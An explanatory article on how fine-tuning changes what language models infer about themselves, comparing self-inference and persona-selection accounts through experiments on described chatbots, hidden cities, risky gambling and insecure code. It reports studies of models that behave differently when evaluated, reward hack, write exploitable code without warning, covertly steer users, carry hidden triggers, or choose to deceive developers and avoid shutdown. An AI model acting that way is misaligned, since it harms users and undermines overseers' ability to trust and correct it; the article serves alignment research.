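# How language models infer what they are from fine-tuning data

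## Fine-tuning and two accounts of how it changes a model's character

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to give a general model a particular skill or manner, such as writing code in a house style or refusing certain requests. The effects often extend beyond the kind of behaviour shown in the examples. A model trained on one narrow habit may behave differently on unrelated questions, and may describe itself differently when asked.

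Two competing accounts try to explain why fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour beyond the examples it was trained on. On the self-inference account, the model learns facts about itself from fine-tuning, and those facts then shape its other behaviour. On the persona-selection account, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to act like characters that fit the new examples, which it learned to imitate much earlier from ordinary text. Both accounts concern how a late stage of training acts on what the model learned in an early one, so this section begins with the stages of training.

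### How a chat model comes to answer as the Assistant

A language model is a neural network that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pre-training, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

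People wrote most of the training text, and much of it is about people, so a model that predicts it well has to track what people want and how they behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Predicting a plausible continuation, such as David writing a lukewarm reference, requires some grasp of his motives. Researchers call a character that a model can simulate, with its linked traits, a persona. In novels and on forums, for example, a reckless driver is often a reckless spender too, so a model that predicts those texts well will have learned to infer one trait from the other.

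A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, continues documents and has no settled way of answering questions. Developers can still get answers from it by formatting the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a speaker labeled "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues mention an early version of this method that began the prompt with fourteen sample conversations, all showing a helpful Assistant, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

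Post-training makes that arrangement permanent. Developers collect dialogues with good replies and train the model to reproduce them, or they score the model's own replies and reinforce the ones that score well. Both methods adjust the weights until the Assistant's turns are helpful and accurate without any sample conversations. Much of post-training is itself fine-tuning, but in the experiments that bear on the two accounts, "fine-tuning" usually means one more short round of training, often on a few thousand examples, for a model that already has an Assistant.

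Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguish the Assistant from the network that generates its lines. The Assistant is something like a character in a story, and one can discuss its beliefs and wishes as one would any fictional character's. It is harder to say whether those words apply to the network. This distinction makes every self-report (what a model says about its own habits or nature when asked) ambiguous. "I am careful with money" could be a statement about the network or a line that suits the character.

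### Reasoning from the prompt and reasoning from training

A model reasons out of context when it uses information it met only in training, not in the prompt, to answer or act in a new situation. Suppose a chat model recommends the steeper of two ski runs. If the prompt included an instruction to favour danger, the model reasoned from the prompt. If its training data contained the same question about the same runs, it needed only memory. But if it was trained on questions about money, and the prompt didn't mention danger, then its recommendation was an example of out-of-context reasoning.

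Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) require that a training document influence the model's output even though spotting the link between document and prompt takes real understanding. They also bar the model from writing out intermediate steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, bases the definition on that last condition. For example, if a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts internally, whereas a model that first writes "1989" is reasoning in context. Evans concedes that one often cannot be sure the model has not memorised the answer. He adds that some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many examples. That possibility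 is important for habits, because thousands of examples can share a habit that none of them states.

Fine-tuning examples can convey such information by showing it or stating it. Demonstration data show a behaviour without describing it. For example, a question offers a choice between a 50% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $1,000, and the Assistant picks the 5% chance. Declarative data state facts about a model or character without showing the behaviour, as in "This assistant prefers long odds." *Tell, don't show* (2023) similarly distinguishes demonstrations for the model to imitate from descriptions that contain information about its outputs. Developers mostly teach behaviour by demonstration, but *Programming by Backprop* (2025) points out that much pre-training text consists of rules, instructions and descriptions that never show anyone carrying them out.

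The out-of-context step for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations is to describe a habit that it has only practised, while for a model fine-tuned on declarative data it is to behave as the data describes.

### Adapters and steering vectors

Researchers who fine-tune a model often leave its original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a small set of added weights beside them, which people now call a LoRA adapter. A layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a large matrix *W*. With the adapter in place the output is

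*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices, and only they change in training. *B* starts at zero, so at the outset the adapter has no effect. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, and the number *r* is the adapter's rank. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that Hu and colleagues quote for OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it holds 24,576.

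An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. At rank 1, the input affects only how much of one fixed direction the adapter adds. Even rank-1 adapters can have many trainable weights in total. Thinking Machines counts about three million in a set that covers every matrix of a model with eight billion weights.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. The steering vector *v* is a fixed list of the same length. Researchers add it while the model runs, so that the activations *h* become *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the effect. To find a *v* for boldness, they can subtract the average activations on cautious answers from the average on bold ones. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes a variant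 that trains a classifier to separate two behaviours and uses the direction at right angles to the boundary. Researchers can also learn *v* from examples, much as they would train an adapter. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) warn that the effect varies a lot between samples and is often the opposite of the one intended.

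A rank-1 adapter that added the same amount of its one direction to every input would effectively be a steering vector. Both tools matter to the dispute because they limit what a model can learn. If one direction is enough to produce both a new habit and a new self-description, then what the model learned must be simple enough for one direction to represent, and the rest of the network must already contain whatever else is needed to produce them.

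### A model that learns only to gamble

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on several thousand questions, each offering two gambles with the same average payout. The training answer is always the letter of the riskier gamble, and no example contains the word "risk" or comments on the choice. Afterwards, the model advises a user to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and it answers "bold" when asked for one word about its attitude to risk. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a training task much like this one, with no labels to mark which option is risky.

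On the self-inference account, the model has stored a fact about itself that amounts to "I take risks", which makes thousands of the training answers easy to predict. Evans argued in a podcast interview with Filan, *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, that we should expect training to discover hidden structure like this because learning it makes the model much better at predicting individual examples. The model can play many people besides the Assistant, so it also has to store whom the fact is about. Evans suggests that the pronoun "you" acts as a pointer. "Are you cautious?" points to the Assistant and retrieves what the model has stored about it, while "Is my friend Alice cautious?" should not. On this account, the model uses the same stored fact when it gives the bakery advice and when it produces the word "bold".

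On the persona-selection account, a bold character has become more likely. Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give the answer in each training example. Training makes the Assistant more like that character. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 9:1 that the Assistant is a cautious character, who picks the riskier gamble 20% of the time, rather than a bold one, who picks it 80% of the time. Each risky answer multiplies the odds on the bold character by four (0.8/0.2), so five risky answers multiply them by 1,024 and raise them from 1:9 to about 114:1. The model then gives the bakery advice because a bold character would give it. It also describes itself as that character would, and need not consult any record of its own choices to do so.

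The calculation oversimplifies training, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that examples only reweight hypotheses already in the model. In their account, post-training can refine the Assistant as well as select it. Still, they expect it to rely heavily on reuse, because pre-training has already built machinery for simulating people with aims, chat data mostly call for behaviour that a person could plausibly show, and training probably adapts old machinery more readily than it builds new. Like Evans, they argue from what is easier for the network, but the two sides disagree about whether that is storing a fact or using a ready-made character.

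### Where the accounts can differ

If fine-tuning only chooses among known characters, it should struggle to produce a trait that none of them has. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, places the refinements of post-training "roughly within the space of existing personas". Suppose a model is trained to take the riskier gamble only when the two prizes add up to an odd number. A model that learns facts about itself could learn this trait, but a model that only chooses among known characters should struggle to, because no character in a novel behaves that way. More serious examples are comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues list both among traits that are rare in fiction, and they recommend writing characters with such traits into the training text.

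The forum post *role playing vs self modelling* argues that a model has evidence about what it is, including text about language models, the results of its own actions during training, and perhaps its own internal states. The post predicts that it would be hard to train a model to be John F. Kennedy, because a Kennedy who writes Python and understands every common language fits that evidence badly. A pure selection view would not explain this difficulty, since it treats Kennedy and the Assistant as equally available.

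This test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as "familiar". Pre-training text includes robots, chatbots, spirits and madmen, and nobody has a list of the characters in it. A defender of persona selection can usually explain an odd trait as a combination of known ones.

The accounts can also differ on whether a model's self-reports must change when its behaviour does. On the persona-selection account, one character produces both, so a change in the Assistant's behaviour should bring a matching change in how it describes itself. On the self-inference account, whether the two match depends on what training stored and in what form. A model might learn to choose risky gambles without being able to describe the habit; Evans told Filan that models may or may not be able to verbalise the structure they have learned. Or it might learn to say "I take risks" without changing its choices.

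Yet a mismatch between how a model describes itself and how it behaves would not refute persona selection, since many characters misdescribe themselves, like the gambler who swears he is careful. Marks and colleagues construct a case in which developers train a model that knows what happened at the 2024 Olympics to deny knowing it. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies. It could also switch, for Olympic questions only, to an honest character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The system's denial is false either way, but in the second case the character is not lying. The relevant question about a mismatch is therefore whether any believable character would speak and act that way.

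Suppose the model trains without the gambling examples, only on the statement "This assistant prefers long odds" in many wordings. If facts about itself drive a model's behaviour, the statement alone should change its choices, provided that the model applies it to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this condition with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He knows this fact but lacks self-locating knowledge, so he will not act on it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

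Marks and colleagues' persona selection account can also explain the effects of training on bare statements, since a sentence about the Assistant is evidence about its character, just as a risky choice is. A statement is a better test between the two accounts when it doesn't suggest an obvious character. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) train models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the file of weights or the one running process. They define a self-conception as a model's representation of what "I" refers to, along with its judgements about whether that thing survives a given change. They filter every preference, intention and value judgement out of the training text. "I am my weight file" doesn't suggest a familiar character with known preferences, so if training on it changed what a model chose to do, the model would seem to have drawn consequences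 from a fact. A defender of persona selection could answer that nearly every character in fiction protects whatever it takes itself to be, and that the model's new choices come from this pattern.

### One process at two levels

Proponents of persona selection have an answer each time, perhaps because the two accounts describe one process at two levels. A model that raises the odds that the Assistant is a bold character already represents, in some form, that the Assistant is bold. If the model's "I" means the Assistant, then reweighting the characters and storing a fact about itself are the same change. The persona-selection account describes the material the model draws on, while the other describes what the model has come to represent. Anthropic even uses the rival account's vocabulary when it writes that a model "infers" the Assistant's traits from the Assistant's conduct.

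Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has a representation of the relevant concept, such as boldness, and that circuits for many different tasks already use it. Fine-tuning would then push the model's activations towards that representation. This mechanism fits both accounts, since the result could be described as a change in the model's character or as the model learning something about itself.

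The two accounts differ if "I" can refer to something other than the Assistant, or if a model learns a fact about itself that no mixture of known characters would provide. If a model's choices and self-descriptions change together in a way that is predictable from familiar fictional characters, both accounts fit equally well.

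## Two early experiments: a chatbot described but never shown, and a city never named

The self-inference account requires a model to find a fact that its training examples imply but never state, and to change its behaviour to fit a fact about itself. Researchers tested something like each ability separately before anyone tested them together. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on written descriptions of chatbots and checked whether the models would then behave as described. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on thousands of distances from an unnamed city and asked which city it was. The models are now several generations old and their success rates are mostly of historical interest, but later experiments borrowed heavily from both designs.

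### A chatbot known only from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and one simple task. They fine-tuned base models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1, in several sizes) on sentences such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The training data contained no German replies and no examples of the other six tasks. The test prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input without mentioning its task. The standard prompt was 'Pangolin is given the input "What's the weather like?"', followed by "Pangolin:". To pass, the model had to continue in German.

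The first attempt failed. Berglund and colleagues wrote one sentence describing each chatbot and trained the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of each sentence. It performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%. They leave open why paraphrasing helps. Plausibly, a model can predict a repeated sentence by memorising its words, but 300 differently worded sentences are easier to predict if it stores what they have in common.

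Adding three more chatbots, whose descriptions came with 50 worked examples each, raised accuracy again. One of these, Barracuda, spoke French, and the training data showed it doing so. A model could learn from such examples that a chatbot's description predicts what it does, without seeing any of the seven tested tasks performed. The largest GPT-3 averaged 37% on the standard prompt, and the three smaller versions averaged 29%, 14% and 10%. Worked examples without paraphrases did not help.

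These averages conceal huge differences between tasks. The largest GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Chatbot | Described task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in the input | 10% |
| Narwhal | State the sentiment of the input | 10% |
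| Pangolin | Reply in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Pangolin has become the usual example of the experiment, and Marks and colleagues write that the trained model responds in German when told to respond as Pangolin. However, the largest GPT-3 essentially never responded in German on the standard prompt. The only task it performed perfectly requires just repeating a memorised phrase. The antonym and calling-code tasks are better evidence, because the model had to use a description to produce answers that the descriptions did not contain.

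Even the smallest models could say what each chatbot does when the question was phrased in a new way, but they were much worse at doing it themselves. Part of the gap is due to small models being less capable at the tasks, since they also did worse when the prompt itself contained the task description. Still, the gap means that a model can store a description and repeat it on request without acting on it.

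A description that hardly affects behaviour can still matter later. Berglund and colleagues took a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, already trained on the descriptions, and trained it further by reinforcing high-scoring replies. The prompt asked Pangolin, in English, for a film review, and the score for a reply *y* was

*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · German(*y*)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German(*y*) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Models that had read about Pangolin were replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average score reached 9.16. Models trained on the same data minus the Pangolin descriptions never discovered the bonus and levelled off at about 0.94. Reinforcement can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. In the earlier test, a LLaMA of this size had replied in German as Pangolin 9% of the time,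 which would be plenty to start from.

The model can pass this test without taking itself to be Pangolin. The standard prompt mentions Pangolin in the third person, and a base model continues the text, so it can pass by predicting what a chatbot called Pangolin would write. This is close to what the persona-selection account describes, although Pangolin did not exist in the pre-training text, so the model had to assemble the character from a new name and a task it already knew.

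### When the fact takes two steps

In a harder version, the prompt did not name Pangolin either, but referred to "Latent's AI assistant". Separate training documents mentioned that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. No document mentioned both Latent and German, so the model had to combine two facts. The best model, a LLaMA with 13 billion weights, averaged 9%. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions, although the largest of them had failed at German in the easier version with the standard wording. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning could explain those replies. The results also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

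A model might need this two-step reasoning to use what it reads about itself. For example, it might learn from one set of documents that a certain system never bargains, and from another that it is that system. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied why such combinations fail. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models learned the single facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing it down, they did no better than chance. Making a model store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in the right order, did not help either.

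The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when they already knew one of the facts from pre-training. A model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. If the same limits apply to facts about the model itself, a model that had just learned "I take risks" could combine this with what it learned in pre-training about people who take risks, but would be poor at combining it with a second new fact. The self-inference account would then depend on existing knowledge of character types nearly as much as the rival account does.

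### Statements about a real model, and about AIs in general

Later researchers wrote training documents about the model they were training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents about its own coding style. According to the documents, Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code only when someone is evaluating the model. After training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

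This is better evidence for self-inference than Pangolin is, because the documents describe the model by name and no stock character adds type hints only when being evaluated. Marks and colleagues still count it as evidence for persona selection, because they treat any statement about the Assistant as evidence about its character. Someone who behaves differently when watched is also a familiar character.

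*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, studied a more worrying trait: reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make the behaviour either more or less common.

Most of what a model reads about AI is not about that model in particular. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested what such text does by pre-training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI. The other two read the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents (news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on) in which AIs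 faced a high-stakes decision and chose badly, or chose well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would typically help an AI to gain resources, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The models chose it at these rates before any post-training:

| Pre-training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
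|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters more because Tice and colleagues had generated nearly 3,000 documents about AIs in similar situations for each scenario in the middle column. A good score in the middle column could therefore come largely from training on similar examples. The benefit of reading about good AIs carried over to the scenarios in the right-hand column, but the harm from reading about bad ones did not.

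All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the documents about bad AIs only late in pre-training, some of the harm survived. They could do only one training run per condition, and a forced choice between two actions is a crude measure of what a model would do.

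Neither set of documents was about the model being trained, so the model had to apply what it had read about AIs to the role the prompt gave it. That step fits both accounts, so the experiment doesn't favour either.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closer to isolating the step in which a model applies a claim about AIs in general to itself. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that promoted animal welfare. One set asserted that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals, and another made the case for animal welfare without mentioning AI. Models trained on the first set showed noticeably more compassion on a 26-question test. Text about a trait evidently has more effect if it attaches the trait to the role that the model plays.

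But the effect did not last. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents scored 77% on the test and one trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%, although the documents also supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After further training on 5,000 unrelated samples, both scored about 52%. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' models kept their advantage through more than two million post-training conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they started from a model that had already been through post-training. But order can't be the whole explanation, because they started from a base model when comparing the two sets of documents, and ordinary fine-tuning still removed much of the compassion.

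### From scattered distances to a city

In all of these experiments, the training text describes the trait or AIs that have it. Treutlein and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which no single document reveals the fact. They were concerned that even if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text, the model might still reconstruct it from hints.

They define the task with a hidden fact *z*, which they call a latent, drawn from a set of possibilities *Z*. One function, φ<sub>T</sub>, determines what training documents the fact gives rise to, and another, φ<sub>E</sub>, determines the test questions:

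*D* = {*d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>n</sub>} ~ φ<sub>T</sub>(*z*)  and  *Q* ~ φ<sub>E</sub>(*z*)

The model trains on the documents *D* and then answers the questions *Q* with none of those documents in its prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require having learned *z*. A model does inductive out-of-context reasoning if it infers *z* from many documents in training and then uses it to answer *Q*. For a model trained to gamble, *z* would be that the Assistant takes risks, *D* would be the thousands of choices between gambles, and *Q* would include the question about opening a bakery.

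In the city task, *z* was the identity of five cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which were given names such as "City 50337". Each training document gave either the distance or the compass direction between one of these cities and a known city. A single distance places City 50337 on a circle around the known city. A distance from a second known city generally narrows the location to two points, and a distance from a third determines which is correct.

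The researchers made this harder in several ways. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess from nearby cities. They added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction to each distance, rounded the result to the nearest hundred and converted half of the distances to miles. They paired each place with 500 known cities and asked two kinds of question in five phrasings each, which made 5,000 documents per place. Comparisons among the coded places added another 45 per place, for a total of 25,225 documents across five places.

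Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on such data, with new code numbers and phrasings each time. For distant cities that had not appeared in training, the models' distances were off by 283 km on average, which shows only that they had learned the training task. When asked for the name of the city behind a code, the models gave the right one 56% of the time. They also picked a typical local dish with 57% probability from five options, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries. No training document mentioned food. The dish question takes two steps, from the code to France and from France to its cooking. The models could presumably manage it because they knew the second step before fine-tuning, which is the same reason Balesni and colleagues found.

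Every prompt helped the models by stating that the codes stood for real cities and that the assistant had access to the list, which indicated the kind of fact to infer. The choice of cities also mattered. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London, but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues attribute these errors to a strong pre-training bias towards famous places, and they chose five very large cities to avoid it.

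We would expect the Ankara error if fine-tuning mostly selects among candidates to which the model already assigned high probability. If the same is true of character, a model trained on the habits of an unusual person might adopt the most similar famous type instead. But selection and inference are hard to tell apart here, because anyone who reasons from noisy evidence also starts from what seemed likely beforehand.

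### Functions and coins

In another task, the hidden facts were the definitions of 19 simple functions. The researchers gave each function a meaningless six-letter name and trained GPT-3.5 to predict its outputs. Each training example applied a function to a whole number between −99 and 98, and might show, for instance, that the function turned 19 into 6. The researchers then asked the model to write each function's definition in Python.

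A model might often write "x + 14" whatever it had learned. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues also shuffled the prompts to measure how often the model gave the same definition when asked about other functions. A model that always wrote one of the 19 definitions but ignored the function's name would be right about 5% of the time. The trained models clearly beat this baseline for most of the simple functions and could often compute inverses too. They did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3*x* + 2.

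The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but, for reasons that are hard to explain, showed no sign of having identified *x* + 5, for which they often wrote *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. They seem to have learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. In a separate run, though, they could define functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883. That function is unlikely to appear often in pre-training data, so the models must have inferred the constant from the fine-tuning data. The selection account would therefore have to allow for a model selecting a familiar form and then adjusting it, much as Marks and colleagues allow for post-training to refine the Assistant.

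The coin task tested how much scattered evidence a model can add up. Each example reported a single flip of one of four coins. Two were fair, and the other two were biased, one towards heads and one towards tails, with a probability of 0.7 in half of the training runs and 0.8 in the rest. Telling 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so recalling a few examples would not be enough. When asked which of the two probabilities was correct, every model favoured 0.8, so many would have given the wrong answer. But the models trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly, and the strength of this preference was enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had also exaggerated the bias in training, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

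Cities, functions and coins all have names that a model can associate with what it learns, but habits usually don't, so Treutlein and colleagues ran a version with no names. Each example applied one of two functions to three numbers without identifying the function. Afterwards, they asked the models which functions they could have been computing. The models chose the right pair from a list more often than the baseline, but their accuracy was low. This task is the closest of them all to asking a model about its own behaviour.

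### Where the inference happens

The fine-tuned models probably worked out the answers during training, rather than memorising the examples and working out the answers when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and on cities and coins it did no better than the baseline. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little difference. If a model can't identify the city with the distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by silently recalling them.

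The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and the researchers chose tasks to showcase learning during training and did not try to improve the results from putting the documents in the prompt. GPT-4o did better with the documents in its prompt than GPT-3.5 had, though still worse than fine-tuned models on the city task. More direct evidence has to come from examining the network's internals, as Wang and colleagues later did when they looked for what training on the city and function tasks had changed.

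### An attempt to join the halves

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, combined the two lines of work. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, again without examples of their behaviour: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which gives only wrong answers to yes-or-no questions; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then began a conversation in which the model's own earlier replies, written in advance, were all in German, and asked it for its name. GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. To do this, the model has to infer its identity from its apparent behaviour, by connecting the German replies to the description of Pangolin in its training data.

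GPT-4o could name only one chatbot in three from its replies. It was less likely to call itself Axolotl after a run of replies full of vowels than with no replies at all, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but the behaviour was visible in the conversation. The training data also contained hundreds of statements linking Pangolin to German.

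None of this work tests whether a model can learn a fact about itself from examples alone. Berglund and colleagues and Hua and colleagues gave the model the fact directly, so it only had to act on it. Treutlein and colleagues required the model to infer the fact, but the fact was about a city, a function or a coin. A model could be very good at identifying an unnamed city and still be unable to infer that it had become reckless with money.

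## Models that describe habits they were only shown: risk, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues showed that a model can infer some facts about itself from examples alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of a habit that the data never described, then asked the model about itself. The fine-tuning included no practice at answering such questions. Models trained to take risky gambles called themselves bold. When asked about their limitations, models trained to write insecure code said that they sometimes wrote code with vulnerabilities, and they could sometimes say which ones.

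### Three habits that no example names

The gambling task is a real version of the earlier example of a model that learns only to gamble, except that one of the two options is now safe. For example, the model might choose between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The prizes vary widely. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, which reproduced the result on Google's Gemma 3 12B, describes a set of 288 questions, including a choice between a meme that will definitely get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a single letter, and the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model can't succeed just by favouring one letter.

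In the insecure-code task, a user asks for a program, such as one that copies a file, and the Assistant writes code that an attacker could exploit. The Assistant does not warn the user, and nothing in the example labels the code as insecure.

In the word game, Make Me Say, the model tries to get a user to say a secret word, such as "ring", in conversation without saying it first. The user doesn't know that a game is under way, and the model wins only if the user also fails to work out the word. Betley and colleagues left out the part of each training transcript in which the user says the word. A model might therefore train on many conversations that drift towards weddings and bells, but none in which the user says "ring".

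In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three tasks on open models. Their test questions include "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "What word do you want the user to say?". The Assistant never describes itself in the training data, so the data contain no answers to these questions. Memorising the examples, which consist of letters, programs and small talk, is therefore not enough. To answer correctly, a model has to find what the examples have in common and connect that to the word "you".

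### The Assistant's habit or everyone's

A model that calls itself bold may have learned less about itself than its answer suggests. Evans, the senior author, told Filan that a model trained only on the Assistant's risky choices also tends to describe "my friend Alice" as a risk-taker. Filan suggested that the model may have learned that everyone makes risky choices, since every choice in the training data is risky.

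When the training set also showed Alice choosing cautiously, the model described Alice as cautious and itself as bold. Evans thinks this supports his idea that "you" points to the Assistant. Filan was less convinced, because a model could presumably learn to be bold when a prompt mentions red and cautious when it mentions blue, and "you" and "Alice" might be similar cues. Either way, the model attached the habit specifically to the Assistant only when training contrasted the Assistant with someone else. This is a problem for the self-inference account, which requires the fact to be about the model.

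Following Betley and colleagues, the *Interim Research Report* posed its questions as bare text rather than as a user's turn in a chat, because in a chat the model tended to reply that it was a language model and had no personality. The Assistant that post-training produced evidently has a stock answer to questions about its character, and the researchers had to avoid it to see the answer learned in fine-tuning.

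Betley and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell that its habit has a hidden trigger. For example, they trained models to gamble only when the user's message included a greeting, then asked the models whether their behaviour depended on some incidental feature of the prompt. On average, these models gave "yes" a higher probability than control models, whose training data contained the same greetings at random. But results varied a lot between training runs on the same data, and Evans told Filan that it was very unclear how robust the effect was.

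The *Interim Research Report* failed to reproduce the earlier result. In one version of the experiment, the original Gemma model and the control both claimed to have a trigger more often than the models that had one. Gemma may be too small for the task, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

### How little training it takes

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change to a model could produce these self-reports. They used Gemma-2-9B for the gambles, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B for the code, and Gemma-2-27B for the word game, with two secret words, "ring" and "spring". For each task, they trained a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer and compared it with a full adapter on every layer (the paper gives its rank as 32 in one place and 64 in another). They also tried two steering vectors. One was the main direction in which the rank-1 adapter moved the model's activations, and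 they trained the other directly on the examples. The table shows the percentage of answers they classified as self-aware, meaning the answer matched the trained habit.

| Change to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Full adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
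| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-1 adapter matched the full one on gambles and code but did somewhat worse on the word game. Its scores come from its best layer, so they slightly overstate its performance. A single vector did about as well as the rank-1 adapter, presumably because, as Wang and colleagues hypothesise, the model already represents ideas such as boldness and the vector only has to steer it towards them.

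Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for untrained models, so even a score of 100% is hard to interpret. "Risk or safety?" has only two sensible answers, and a model might pick "risk" for reasons unrelated to training. Another of their tests provides a rough substitute for the missing scores. They trained the gambling and code habits separately on the same Qwen model, then used each vector while asking about the other habit. With a gambling vector, 18–22% of answers matched the insecure-code habit, and with a code vector, 10–11% matched the gambling habit. The model therefore seems to make either claim fairly rarely without the relevant training, so that training probably accounts for most of the effect in the table.

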